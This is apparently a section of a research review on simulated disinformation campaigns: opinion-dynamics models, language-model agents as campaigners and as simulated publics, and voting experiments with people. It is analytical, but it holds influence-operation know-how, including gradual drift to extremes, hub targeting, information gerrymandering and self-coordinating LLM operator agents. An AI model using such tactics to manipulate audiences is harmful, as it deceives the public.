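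Targeting also has mixed results under bounded confidence, where people listen only to opinions close to their own. In *Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks*, Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues (2026) used 20 artificial networks of 1,000 people, with 50 runs on each for every setting. Opinions started evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the distance at which people stopped listening varied between 0.05 and 0.25. The researchers turned between 0.1% and 2% of people into stubborn agents whose opinion stayed at 1. Choosing the most central people instead of random ones raised the final average opinion from about 0.55 to 0.65 when there were few stubborn agents, but the gain was about half as large when there were many.

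The stubborn agents did much better when they started at 0.5 and moved to 1 in small steps. A single agent could then bring at least 85% of the population to the extreme. This worked partly because, at the start, 30% of people are willing to listen to someone at 0.5, but only 15% to someone at 1. As those people move, they bring others within reach. With this approach, central targets lost their advantage, and at 2% random targets did better. Central agents gathered a large crowd at 0.5 so quickly that the crowd lost contact with people further away and could not bring them along when it moved on.

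The 85% figure is weak evidence of how much one real troll could achieve. Nobody in the model has an anchor, so even a slight influence prevails if it lasts long enough, as with the tiny budgets in the averaging games. The simulation also allows 10,000 rounds, divided into six equal stages. At one round a day, the agent would need almost 23 years to get from 0.5 to 1. Tarantino and colleagues found similar results on networks of 2,000 people, but they used only one range of confidence distances, the parameter that matters most to their explanation.

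Tumu and colleagues' solver put most of its budget into the best-connected tenth of users, but it assumed that people can take in every message and will listen to everyone, however extreme. One simulation limits users' feeds and the other limits their tolerance, and each limit removes much of the advantage of hubs. An operator would need to know which limit applies to its audience before paying extra for influencers.

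### Dense networks and what people learn from them

Mostagir and colleagues found that a dense network protects people because it connects them to others who know the truth. In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026), nobody starts out knowing anything. Fifty agents gossip about how honest each of them is. Their actual honesty, meaning how often they say what they think, is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Listeners use a form of Bayesian reasoning to judge whether a message is sincere, and one lie in ten comes with a visible giveaway, like a blush.

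The "mass influencing agent" always lies and tries to make everyone think it is honest. It praises itself in front of groups of agents it considers honest, and in private it flatters dishonest agents, which gives them a reason to speak well of it. Kainz and colleagues compared it with an ordinary agent that also always lies, in three kinds of network. In a small-world network, agents form small groups with some links between them. In a ring, they talk mainly to a couple of neighbours, and in a dense network any agent may talk to any other. The table shows the liar's reputation after 300 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 100 runs per setting.

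| Network | Ordinary liar | Mass influencing agent | The same, when others pick topics at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | about 0.4 | commonly above 0.6, often above 0.95 | about 0.1 |
| Ring | about 0.4, occasionally near 1 | sometimes near 1, sometimes below 0.2 | about 0.2 |
| Dense | about 0.4 | mostly 0.5 to 0.95 | about 0.1 |

Density prevented the manipulator's most extreme successes. Members of a group in a small-world network kept repeating the manipulator's praise to one another, but partners in a dense network changed too often for that. Members of the dense network still didn't expose the liar, and they gradually agreed on a wrong answer.

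Changing the subject did expose the liar. Agents normally prefer to gossip about those they already hear a lot about, so the manipulator becomes everyone's favourite topic. When the others picked their topics at random, its reputation collapsed in all three networks. In small-world networks it fell noticeably even if only a quarter of the agents did so. Kainz and colleagues recommend that people diversify the topics they engage with. This goes well beyond the model, in which every topic is an agent's honesty. An agent that changes the subject therefore learns whom to trust, but a newspaper reader who turns from politics to football does not.

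Kainz and colleagues also tested 16 combinations of the elements of the manipulator's strategy in small-world networks. A larger audience mattered most. With that larger audience, combining self-praise and flattery worked best, but using either alone worked worse than ordinary lying because it made the manipulator easier to catch. The simulation included only one manipulator, so it can't show what happens when several compete.

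In other settings, denser links can help or harm the same audience. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Scientists compare a familiar treatment, A, which works half the time, with a new one, B, which in fact works slightly more often. They share results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers initially lean towards A. They learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who forwards all the genuine studies that happen to favour A and no others. In many settings, the scientists correctly concluded that B was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that A was.

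A short calculation shows how this can happen. A Bayesian reader in the model judges B by its score, the number of times it worked minus the number of times it failed. If B works 55% of the time, a study with ten trials scores +1 on average. But 26% of such studies have more failures than successes, and the propagandist forwards only these. Counting the omitted studies as zero, the forwarded material averages −0.79 per study. If 20 scientists are all testing B, the propagandist contributes about −16 per round on average, and a policymaker needs to consult 16 of the 20 to outweigh this.

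| Trials per study | How often B works | Studies that favour A | Scientists out of 20 a policymaker must consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 41% | even 20 are not enough |
| 10 | 55% | 26% | 16 |
| 100 | 55% | 13% | 2 |
| 20 | 70% | 2% | 1 |

Weatherall and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 runs per setting and varied the number of scientists, the size of studies, the advantage of B and the number of scientists consulted. Larger studies, clearer effects and consulting more scientists all protected the policymakers. Adding scientists whom the policymakers didn't consult often made things worse, because it gave the propagandist more material. A propagandist who could pay for research did best by splitting the money among the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 trials split into studies of one trial each, it could publish about 450 failures and no successes.

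The scientists' own network had opposite effects depending on the size of the studies. When B worked 70% of the time and each study had 20 trials, policymakers did better if the scientists formed a ring. When B worked 55% of the time and each study had five trials, policymakers did better if every scientist talked to every other. Scientists agree faster in a dense network, and the simulation stops when they agree. The extra time in a ring moves policymakers toward the truth in the first case and toward the propagandist's position in the second.

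The policymakers count a study twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist became weaker, especially against policymakers who consulted many scientists, but the overall pattern remained. The more important assumption is that the policymakers, though rational about each study, never ask why the forwarded studies all point the same way. Readers who understood the selection, as Sonin's citizens do, would discount the forwarded studies. Selection can also slow the policymakers' acceptance of B without bad intent, as it did in another version where a journalist reported one study from each side in every round.

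More links therefore protect people if they bring in independent evidence or help people work out whom to trust, but not if everyone is repeating what one source says about itself.

### Organised opposition

*Modeling Disinformation and the Effort to Counter It* (Rajabi, Gunaratne and colleagues, 2020) simulates two organised groups with opposite aims, "conspirators" and "inoculators". Each agent's opinion is a number, and the correct opinion is 1. Ordinary people start anywhere between 0 and 2, while conspirators always hold 0 and inoculators always hold 1. Ordinary people average their opinions when they meet, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, and someone influenced by a conspirator or inoculator moves halfway towards that agent's opinion. The networks have 50 to 200 ordinary people and a few hubs.

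As the share of inoculators among the campaigners rose, the median opinion moved towards the truth. Opinions were most spread out when one group made up about a quarter of the campaigners, and least spread out when one group made up nearly all of them or the two groups were equal. Rajabi and colleagues conclude that inoculation often polarises the public, and warn in their subtitle that the treatment can be worse than the disease. Whether it is worse depends on whether the harm in question is polarisation or belief in the falsehood. If there are hardly any inoculators, opinions are close together because nearly everyone believes the falsehood. When inoculators have brought only part of the population round to the truth, the population is more polarised, but few people would call it worse off.

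The low spread at equal numbers is also puzzling. If agents met at random, the same rules would produce the widest spread when the two groups were equal. The dip presumably comes from the network's shape or the choice of targets, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

In a second experiment, the parameters give just one conspirator and one inoculator among 100 people. The conspirator targeted the most central person, and the researchers varied how central the inoculator's target was. When that target was more than moderately central, the median opinion swung unpredictably between extremes. In three runs on the same network, most people ended up near the falsehood when the inoculator's target was peripheral, most ended up near 0.5 when it was the most central person, and the population split when it was in between. The paper doesn't give the number of runs per setting, so it is hard to know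 how much of the swing is due to chance.

Guo, Valinejad and Cho, in *Effect of Disinformation Propagation on Opinion Dynamics*, simulated a repeated game between attackers, users and a platform administrator. In each interaction, an attacker can blur a true message, reverse it, withhold it or push the falsehood directly. Users can ignore a message, accept it, or accept it and pass it on. They can also add or drop friends, and the administrator can close an account that at least three users have reported. Players pick the option with the highest expected payoff, based on what they have seen others do.

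Each opinion in this game consists of shares of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. Someone who has seen three pieces of evidence for a claim and one against has 0.5 belief, 0.17 disbelief and 0.33 uncertainty. Guo and colleagues compared five rules for updating these opinions in a population of 1,000, using activity data from Twitter accounts and 100 runs of 200 interactions. A tenth of the population always spread the truth and another tenth always spread the falsehood. When users gave more weight to sources that were certain, most came to believe the truth. When they gave more weight to sources that agreed with them, they split into two camps.

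Guo, Cho and Lu (2022) varied the share of attackers from 5% to 25% in a follow-up, *Mitigating Influence of Disinformation Propagation Using Uncertainty-Based Opinion Interactions*. Whatever the share, hardly any users who favoured sources that were certain of their opinions ended up believing the falsehood. At 25%, most users who favoured like-minded sources did.

The rule gives a source more weight the less uncertain it is, and in this model a committed liar is as certain as a committed truth-teller, so the result is not a reason to trust confident people. The rule protects users from attackers who blur messages, but not from those who lie outright. Much of the remaining advantage probably comes from the administrator, which closed accounts in the population that favoured less uncertain sources but none in the population that favoured like-minded ones. The administrator also judges its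 options by how close they bring users to the true opinion, so it has to know the truth already, which real moderators often don't.

Play in the simulation was also far from equilibrium. Users saw others' moves imperfectly and ignored at least half of the messages under every rule, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they would accept messages far more often. The results don't show whether hubs are good targets, because Guo and colleagues always drew both liars and truth-tellers from the best-connected fifth of the population.

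### When a correction arrives

The rules in these simulations imply quite different conclusions about the timing of corrections, although none of the simulations tests the same correction both early and late.

In Rajabi and colleagues' model, each time a campaigner influences someone, that person's previous opinion loses half its weight, so after ten such meetings only about a thousandth of it is left. An early correction therefore soon loses its effect unless it continues, and a correction that continues catches up even if it starts late. The model's inoculators also don't provide inoculation in the usual sense, because they don't make anyone harder to persuade.

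Early correction matters much more when opinions can become fixed. Guo, Cho and Lu found that users who favoured like-minded sources had settled into stable opinions by about the 50th of 200 interactions, so a later correction would have changed little. Under bounded confidence, someone who has drifted far enough from the truth ignores it. A late correction could still work there, but it would have to start close to that person's current opinion and move gradually, like Tarantino and colleagues' stubborn agents.

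In Weatherall and colleagues' model, the order in which policymakers see studies does not affect their final beliefs, because Bayesian updating on the same evidence gives the same result in any order. A quick scientific consensus helps only if the propagandist is winning and stops once the scientists agree, but real lobbyists have continued long after a consensus formed.

Knowing whom to correct early may be even harder. In Kainz and colleagues' small-world networks, manipulators that concentrated on a small group soon gained a high reputation, but the rest of the network later corrected it. Manipulators that spread their efforts widely seemed less successful at first but ended up with the highest reputations, so a platform that acted only against the early successes would have missed them.

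### Why reproducing a familiar pattern is not validation

Researchers often support a simulation model by showing that it produces a familiar pattern, such as a polarised public. Guo, Cho and Lu write that the agreement between their polarised like-minded users and real platforms "proved the effectiveness of our game model". But these users accept opinions similar to their own and drop friends who differ too much, so separate camps are to be expected. The agreement does not support the new parts of the model, such as the payoffs of the attackers and the administrator.

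Many other rules also produce camps, and bounded confidence does so without any campaigner. Tarantino and colleagues limited people's confidence distance to 0.25 partly because this usually leads to two or three large groups, as they think a realistic model should. That is a sensible way to choose a parameter, but it means the groups can't count as evidence for the model.

Lou and colleagues made a more serious attempt to check their model against data. In earlier records from Facebook and Twitter, low-quality and high-quality items had nearly the same distribution of popularity. Their model couldn't reproduce this without fake accounts, but it could with a few. The test was useful because one version of the model failed it. But when the researchers raised the number of followed fake accounts or the deceptiveness of their posts, low-quality items became more popular than high-quality ones,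 as a different study of Twitter had found. Since adjusting these two parameters lets the model fit either finding, it would have matched the data whichever one was true.

This pattern also warrants caution because members of the team had to retract an earlier paper on it after finding an error in their analysis. That paper used the model without fake accounts to ask whether information overload could explain the Facebook data.

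*How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz and colleagues, 2024) models news outlets that gain attention from false stories but lose credibility. In equilibrium, highly partisan outlets spread more misinformation than centrist ones, which matches ratings of 223 real news sources. Competition may well explain the pattern in the ratings, but the same pattern would appear if partisan editors were less likely to check stories they wanted to believe, or if the raters were harsher on outlets with strong opinions.

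A better test would use a prediction on which rival models disagree, with parameters estimated from other data. The results on hubs provide such a prediction. If limited feeds are what matters, courting popular accounts should stop helping once an operation has enough followers, whatever its own accounts say. If limited tolerance is what matters, the benefit should depend on whether the operation's accounts start out moderate or extreme.

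## Simulations with language-model agents

In the simulations described so far, a message is a number or a label, so a clever lie has the same effect as a clumsy one unless the researcher gives them different values. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let researchers simulate campaigns with written messages. In some studies, language models write the campaigners' messages while a numerical rule still determines how the population responds. In others, language models also play the population, and each simulated person rewrites their opinion after reading posts.

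### Language models as campaigners

Nasim, Gilani and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents*, present a simulator in which only the campaigners are language models. A Red agent spreads misinformation in a fictional country and a Blue agent counters it. They take turns broadcasting to a network of people whose opinions are numbers that follow a bounded confidence rule. Each message has a strength, or potency. Red has unlimited resources, but its strongest messages carry a penalty, especially with people who firmly support Blue. Blue's messages use up its resources in proportion to their potency, so it can run out.

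In that simulator, the language models score the potency of their own messages. *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation* (Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim, 2025) uses a separate language model as the judge, so that the campaigners can't give themselves high scores. Its population has 50 people with opinions from −1 to +1. Anyone below −0.5 counts as a Blue supporter and anyone above 0.5 as a Red supporter. Blue starts with 40% of the population and Red with 20%.

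After 100 rounds, the outcome depended on the confidence threshold, the distance at which people stop influencing each other. At a threshold of 0.3, Blue still had 40% and Red had grown to 25%. At 0.9, Blue had 50% and Red 38%, which left few people in the middle.

Qasmi and colleagues also tested heavy use of resources early on. For the first 20 rounds, Blue's messages were 20% more potent but used more resources. Blue's support peaked at 52%, compared with 50% without this boost, a difference of one person in a population of 50. The researchers conclude that this strategy risks exhausting the debunker's resources and weakening its long-term influence. But they stopped these runs after 50 rounds because Blue was using up its resources so quickly, so they did not observe the long-term effects.

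The potency scores are also unreliable. Qasmi and colleagues had two judges score the same messages, and the judges' agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.63 depending on the setting, where 1 is perfect agreement. A message affects the simulated population only through its potency score, so if the judges can't agree on that score, the simulation gains little from having real text.

### An update rule that pushes people apart

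In most bounded confidence models, a higher threshold brings people together, because they listen to a wider range of opinions. Qasmi and colleagues found the opposite, and the update rule printed in their paper may explain why. If two neighbours m and n are less than μ apart, m's opinion becomes

O_m + μ(O_m − O_n)

The usual rule has O_n − O_m in the brackets, which moves m towards n, but the printed version moves m away. With μ at 0.3, someone at 0.4 whose neighbour is at 0.2 moves to 0.46 under the printed rule, instead of 0.34 under the usual one.

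In the printed rule, μ is both the threshold and the step size, so raising it makes people push each other harder and for longer. The table follows two neighbours whose opinions start at 0.4 and 0.2 and are capped at −1 and +1. They take turns updating until their opinions stop changing.

| μ | Final opinions, printed rule | Final opinions, usual rule | Polarisation in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
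| 0.3 | 0.46 and 0.12 | both 0.28 | about 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.94 and −0.04 | both 0.25 | about 70% |
| 0.9 | 1.00 and −0.14 | both 0.22 | about 80% |

Under the printed rule, neighbours stop moving only when they are at least μ apart or agree exactly. When μ is 0.9 on a scale 2 units long, most people have to end up near one of the extremes, so the rule would produce strong polarisation even if neither campaigner sent any messages.

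The code may well differ from the paper. Swapping two letters would correct the formula. Nasim and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, also write that people in their simulator move closer together. The campaigns could also have created the two camps, since the paper gives no formula for how a message's potency changes someone's opinion. But until someone checks the code, the finding that open-minded populations polarise more is weak evidence even about the model.

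### Simulators that keep belief under a fixed rule

Two newer simulators represent the platform in much more detail. *Agent-based simulation of online social networks and disinformation* (Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor et al., 2025) uses a language model only to write posts and replies and to summarise each user's memories. The simulator draws each user's next action (reading, posting, sharing or following someone) from a table of probabilities that depend on the user's last action, personality and type. "Lurkers", for example, rarely post. A separate module runs scripted disinformation campaigns whose steps come from DISARM, a public catalogue of disinformation tactics.

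This makes it easy to see why a simulated user did something. It also means that a user's decision to share doesn't depend on what they have just read, so they are no more likely to share a persuasive lie than a dull one. Buitrago López and colleagues tested whether their networks and posts looked realistic, which is useful for training analysts to recognise a campaign but doesn't show how a campaign affects people.

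*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates up to 100,000 agents and uses language models to choose what users do as well as what they write. Each user's beliefs are still numbers. When a user comes across a relevant post, another language model assesses it, and a rule that the researcher set before the run determines how far the user's belief moves. To measure the campaign's effect, Olejnik and colleagues rerun each simulation without the campaign's operators and take the difference. They state that this difference does not estimate real-world persuasion, and it cannot, because the researcher has already decided how persuadable the users are.

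### A public made of language models

Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, replace the numerical public with 30 language-model agents. Each agent has a persona, including an age, occupation and writing style, and a short written opinion about a claim. In every round, an agent reads the opinions of the four others it follows and any campaign message addressed to it, then rewrites its own opinion. Its initial opinion also carries some weight. A proponent argues that the claim is true, and a challenger argues that it is false. Each can deliver 250 messages to randomly chosen recipients over 25 rounds, which are followed by eight rounds without campaign messages.

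Nasim and Fay had to assign the agents' starting opinions because, when agents chose their own in a pilot, every agent hedged and there was no disagreement to study. A different language model scored the written opinions from −1 (complete rejection) to +1 (complete acceptance) after each run, so the scoring couldn't influence the agents. A second model's scores for 320 of the opinions had a correlation of 0.93 with the first model's, but the researchers did not check either set against human readers.

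The study covers eight claims and 992 runs. Each run with a campaign has a matching run with the same network, personas and starting opinions but no campaigners. Opinions moved even in these matching runs, which Nasim and Fay call baseline drift. Over a run, the average opinion fell by 0.15 on the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths. The starting opinions were the same for every claim, so the difference came from how the language model treats each subject.

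When both campaigners were active on the MMR claim, drift accounted for about two fifths of the total fall in belief. Without matching runs, the whole fall would have seemed to come from the campaigns, making debunking look far more effective than it was.

### Campaigners who argued the other side

Nasim and Fay also had a language model classify every campaign message by the side it took, without telling the model who had sent it. In 97% of its messages on the MMR claim, the proponent argued that the claim was false, typically after opening with a line such as "I will not argue that MMR causes autism". Both campaigns were therefore in effect debunking the claim.

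| Claim | How far campaigners kept to their side | Effect on average opinion, after removing drift |
|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | Proponent opposed the claim in 97% of messages | No campaign raised belief |
| 5G networks harm health | Proponent asserted the claim in 7% and hedged in 55% | No campaign raised belief |
| Approved GM foods pose distinctive health risks | Both sides mostly kept to their side | No campaign raised belief |
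| Three contested claims, on remote work, social media and carbon emissions | Both sides mostly kept to their side | The two sides pulled in opposite directions |
| Nuclear power is the safest large-scale source of electricity | Challenger supported the claim in 22% | Every campaign raised belief |
| Vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths | Challenger supported the claim in 58% | Every campaign raised belief |

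The MMR and 5G results in the last column are weak evidence that the truth wins whoever is campaigning, because the false side hardly made its case on either claim. The claim about GM foods is a better test, because Nasim and Fay class it as mostly false and both campaigners argued their sides. The proponent gained a little ground early on but lost it by the end of the quiet rounds, while the challenger's effect lasted. The simulated public therefore does seem to resist a false claim that someone is promoting, but this result comes from one claim and one population model.

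According to the paper's main text, no effect faded during the quiet rounds on any of the eight claims. However, its more detailed results show that the proponent's early gains on GM foods and 5G did fade.

Refusals like these would not protect the public for long, because an operator who read the output would notice them and switch to a more compliant model. Refusals are a bigger problem for researchers, who often label an agent "misinformation spreader" and assume that it spreads misinformation. Qasmi and colleagues had judges score how clear, relevant and persuasive each message was, but a forceful debunking message from the Red agent could have scored well on all three. They report no check of which side the messages took.

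The effects were small on two of the contested claims, where both sides did make their case. On a 2-unit scale, a campaign about social media and teenagers' mental health moved the average by about 0.05 when it ran alone, and the two sides' effects cancelled out almost exactly when both ran. The average moved even less on the claim about remote work.

### Losing diversity or gaining polarisation

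The agents' opinions also became more alike. Without any campaign, the variance of opinions fell by between 29% and 45%, depending on the claim. This fall was almost unrelated to the size of the drift, so a population can lose much of its disagreement while its average opinion hardly changes. Every campaign reduced the variance further. Nasim and Fay suggest this is because a campaign gives everyone it reaches the same argument, and those who disagree with it most move the furthest.

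Some runs split the agents into two communities, one in which almost all agents rejected the claim and one with mixed views. The campaigns mostly narrowed the gap between the communities and left disagreements within each largely unchanged. On the claim that economies can grow without raising carbon emissions, the challenger had less than half the effect it had in unsorted communities. One community already agreed with the challenger, and the challenger's messages barely changed views in the other.

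Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, found that manipulators increase polarisation. The researchers used Twitter, Reddit and artificial networks, and averaged ten runs per setting. Two to six manipulators were enough for a clear effect, especially when placed in different communities on both sides of the debate.

The two studies probably disagree because their campaigners behave differently. Nasim and Fay's campaigners send messages to people at random, regardless of their opinions. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' manipulators hold the most extreme version of an opinion they already leaned towards, and the best-placed ones are popular members of communities that lean the same way. These manipulators pull both camps towards the extremes. The effect also depended on their persistence. When the researchers let the manipulators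 respond to other people, polarisation often drifted back towards the level it would have had without the manipulators.

The instructions given to the agents matter too. In Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' study, each agent receives a post, its current opinion as a percentage, and a stubbornness score. The instructions state that stubbornness limits movement and that this is common, and ask for a new percentage. This is close to an adoption rule written in English. Nasim and Fay's agents have no stubbornness score and answer in prose. A modeller who replaces equations with a language model still chooses an adoption rule, but part of it is now in the instructions and part is in the model's training, where it is much harder to inspect.

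Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also tried several defences, and none brought polarisation back to its original level. Moderators who always took the opposite side to their neighbours helped against manipulators but could increase polarisation when no manipulators were present. Encouraging everyone to post more worked fairly well, because the manipulators' posts then made up a smaller share of what people read.

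### A timing game with no stable answer

Nasim and Fay also used their population to study when a campaigner should spend its budget. They chose the claim about growth and carbon emissions, on which opinions drifted least. Each side could spend early (rounds 1 to 9), late (rounds 17 to 25) or evenly throughout. An early or late campaign reached nearly everyone in each of its nine rounds, while one spread evenly reached ten people per round. The proponent's payoff was the average opinion after the quiet rounds minus the average in the matching run without a campaign. The challenger tried to minimize this payoff.

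If both sides spend late, the proponent's payoff is 0.03, which it can raise to 0.15 by spending early instead. The challenger then does better by also spending early, which cuts the proponent's payoff to 0.06 and gives the proponent a reason to switch again. The proponent always wants to avoid the challenger's schedule, while the challenger wants to match a proponent that spends early or late. There is therefore no pure-strategy equilibrium, and each side would have to randomise to avoid being predictable.

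The researchers then replayed the same deliveries, to the same people in the same rounds, on a numerical population that followed a bounded confidence rule with an anchor. This game had exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium, in which both sides spend late. One reason to wait is that the anchor removes 30% of a message's remaining effect in each round, leaving about 6% after eight rounds. But late spending remained the equilibrium when Nasim and Fay removed the anchor, so this decay can't be the whole explanation.

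Dhamal and colleagues' two-phase game produced a third result, in which both camps spent their entire budgets early when anchors were strong. Advice on timing evidently depends on the adoption rule at least as much as advice on targeting does.

The evidence for the cycle is suggestive but not strong. Most of the payoffs are averages of eight runs, and their margins of error are between 0.03 and 0.10, about as large as the differences between the payoffs. When Nasim and Fay resampled their runs, 81% of the resulting tables had no pure-strategy equilibrium. That is only somewhat more than the 70% expected for three-by-three tables of random numbers in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

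Nasim and Fay repeated the test twice using only the early and late schedules, once on the claim about vaccination and child deaths and once with the population split into two communities. Both repetitions showed the same pattern of avoiding and matching, which adds some support to the finding. With two schedules per campaign, random numbers would produce that pattern only one time in six. The vaccination result is hard to interpret as a contest because the challenger often argued for the claim. It may only show that two campaigns on the same side achieve more when they take turns.

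### Operators who organise themselves

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, focused more on the operators than on the public. They simulated ten operators promoting a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary users, half of whom sympathised with the campaign. The ordinary users' profiles came from real Twitter accounts active around the 2020 US election. In one version, the operators knew only their goal. In a second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they held regular strategy discussions as well.

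When operators knew only the goal, 82% of their reshares were of one another's posts, perhaps because they were all looking for the same kind of content. This rose to 96% when they also knew who their teammates were, and was 94% when they discussed strategy as well. Ordinary users reshared each operator post an average of 0.75, 1.02 and 1.19 times in these three versions, respectively. The operators' audience did not become more diverse.

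Without a script, these agents developed habits that investigators look for in real operations, such as resharing the same posts and repeating the same phrases. Real operators who used such agents could coordinate a campaign without writing a plan that might leak. The simulation provides much less information about persuasion because it measures hashtag use, and as Orlando and colleagues note, people can use a hashtag without agreeing with the campaign. The study also ran each version only three times.

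More than 80% of sympathetic users adopted the hashtag within ten exposures, while opponents needed more exposures. This might suggest complex contagion among opponents, but the researchers counted posts rather than separate sources, so the result is inconclusive.

### How closely simulated publics resemble people

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the opinions language models express change as people's do, by comparing the two in the same discussions. The researchers recorded 2,788 people in the United States in 697 groups of four, with each group discussing one of 107 controversial topics. Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, then chatted with each of the other three members in turn, writing a short public post before each chat, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers then gave language models the same people's demographic details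 and starting opinions and had them act out the discussions.

The models agreed with one another far too readily. The table shows the average drop in the spread of opinion within a group (its standard deviation) for people and for Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. The last row is for the same model after the researchers trained it further on the human conversations.

| | Fall in spread, public posts | Fall in spread, private ratings |
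|---|---|---|
| People | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Llama, trained on human discussions | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Chuang and colleagues found that people move towards their partner's view in conversation, but the untrained model playing them moved too far. For example, one participant began and ended certain that the mainstream news media do a bad job, while the model playing that person wrote that it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale. Errors were also larger when the models responded to one another than when they responded to what the real participants had written, so small mistakes seem to build up over a conversation. That is worrying for simulations such as Nasim and Fay's, where agents respond to one another for 33 rounds.

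The loss of diversity in Nasim and Fay's population may therefore be mostly a property of language models. But simple equations can have the same fault. A DeGroot rule that Chuang and colleagues fitted to the same discussions reduced the spread of public opinions by 0.37, more than the language model did. Extra training brought the language models closer to people, although their opinions still shifted in somewhat different ways. The benchmark covers short, polite conversations between four strangers, none of whom was running a campaign, so a model that did well on it could still respond to propaganda quite differently from a person.

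Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, investigated where the models' opinions go. They assigned opinions from −2 to +2 to pairs of agents and had them discuss 12 topics, using six language models. They then fitted an equation to the changes in opinion. Its two most important terms are

change in xᵢ = α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β(b − xᵢ)

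The first term is the pull of the other agent, as in the averaging models. The second is the pull of b, the opinion the language model tends to return to on that topic. Both pulls weaken as the discussion continues. Suppose two agents hold opinions of −1 and 0 on whether climate change is important, the model's default b is +2, and both strengths are 0.2. The first agent then moves by 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8, and three quarters of that movement comes from the model's default.

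In effect, the model's default opinion acts as a stubborn agent that influences both participants in every conversation. Brockers and colleagues found that this default explained more of the changes in opinion than any other single factor in all six models. On questions with a scientific consensus, it was usually close to the consensus. That makes debunking easier in a simulation, and it would explain why Nasim and Fay's population drifted away from false claims without any help.

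Some models had another fault that would distort a study of rumours. Llama in particular tended to agree with a statement however the researchers phrased it, so an agent could accept both a claim and its negation. Qwen leaned slightly towards disagreeing. A false claim could therefore gain or lose support just because the researcher reworded it or switched models.

The two more capable models in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, changed their opinions least, and the changes they did make depended more on the other agent's views. Much stronger models now exist, and their defaults may be weaker or only harder to detect. Nasim and Fay's results from late 2026 suggest that the problem persists.

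Researchers can also change the default by training the model. Brockers and colleagues trained separate versions of one model on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement. The version trained on the strongest denial had a default on the denying side. None of the untrained models did, even when the researchers told them to disagree strongly. Researchers can therefore simulate a public that doesn't start out on the side of the fact-checkers. But they also decide how receptive that public is to a falsehood, as they do when they choose a threshold or an anchor weight in the older models.

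## Experiments with people

Experimenters can measure how receptive people are by paying them to take part in a small artificial network and controlling what each of them sees.

### A game about voting

In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) designed a voting game for 24 players in two parties of 12. For four minutes, players can change their voting intention as often as they like. A party wins if it gets more than 60% of the final vote, which takes 15 votes, including at least three from the other party. Each member of the winning party earns 2 units and each member of the losing party 0.5. If neither party wins, nobody earns anything, so players do best when their own party wins but have a reason to switch if they expect it to lose.

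Each player sees a running poll of only six of the 24 players, and the researchers choose which six. Their choice can favour one party even if every player appears in the same number of polls. Suppose everyone starts out supporting their own party. The 12 Yellow players appear in six polls each, so they fill 72 of the 144 places. If those places are spread evenly across the polls of 18 players (all 12 Yellows and six Purples), three quarters of the group sees Yellow ahead by four to two. The other six Purples see only Purples, so Purple wastes half of its places on people who already agree with it. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

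The experiment had 2,520 participants. In the first version, every poll showed three players from each party. Stewart and colleagues estimated from these games how likely people were to back their own party when the poll pointed to a win, a loss or deadlock, early and late in the game. They used the estimates to predict the results of four other versions, two of which included bots that always backed their own party.

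| Version | Average vote share, predicted | Average vote share, observed | Games with a winner, predicted | Games with a winner, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 50% | 48% | 63% | 55% |
| Polls favour one party | 60% | 57% | 47% | 45% |
| Six bots favour one party | 56% | 53% | 19% | 18% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | 50% | 51% | 18% | 15% |
| Bots on both sides | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |

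The vote share in the second and third rows is the favoured party's. The model overestimated it by three points both times but otherwise did well. This is a stricter test than most simulations are given, because the researchers didn't use the last four versions to fit the model.

The bots made up a quarter of the players, but they gained their party less than one vote on average, and it didn't win significantly more games than its rival. They were much better at preventing either party from winning. Because they never voted for the other party, it needed the votes of 15 of the 18 humans to win, and the share of games with any winner fell from 55% to 18%. Such bots would be of little use to a campaigner seeking votes, but very useful to one trying to keep a rival country from deciding anything.

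The players' strategies were consistent with a Nash equilibrium in which some people never compromise. But the players were voters, and the researchers placed the bots themselves. Most of the theory assumes that rival campaigners would find the best positions, which this experiment doesn't test.

The game also contains no disinformation. Every poll is accurate about the six people it covers, and the players know that it covers only part of the group. They also have no prior commitment to their party, because they were randomly assigned to it minutes earlier. Stewart and colleagues point out that people who would rather have deadlock than lose will ignore the polls. The results therefore apply best to loosely held opinions. The researchers found uneven patterns of attention in American political blogs and Twitter discussions, but those records don't show whether the patterns changed anyone's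 vote.

### Learning from neighbours

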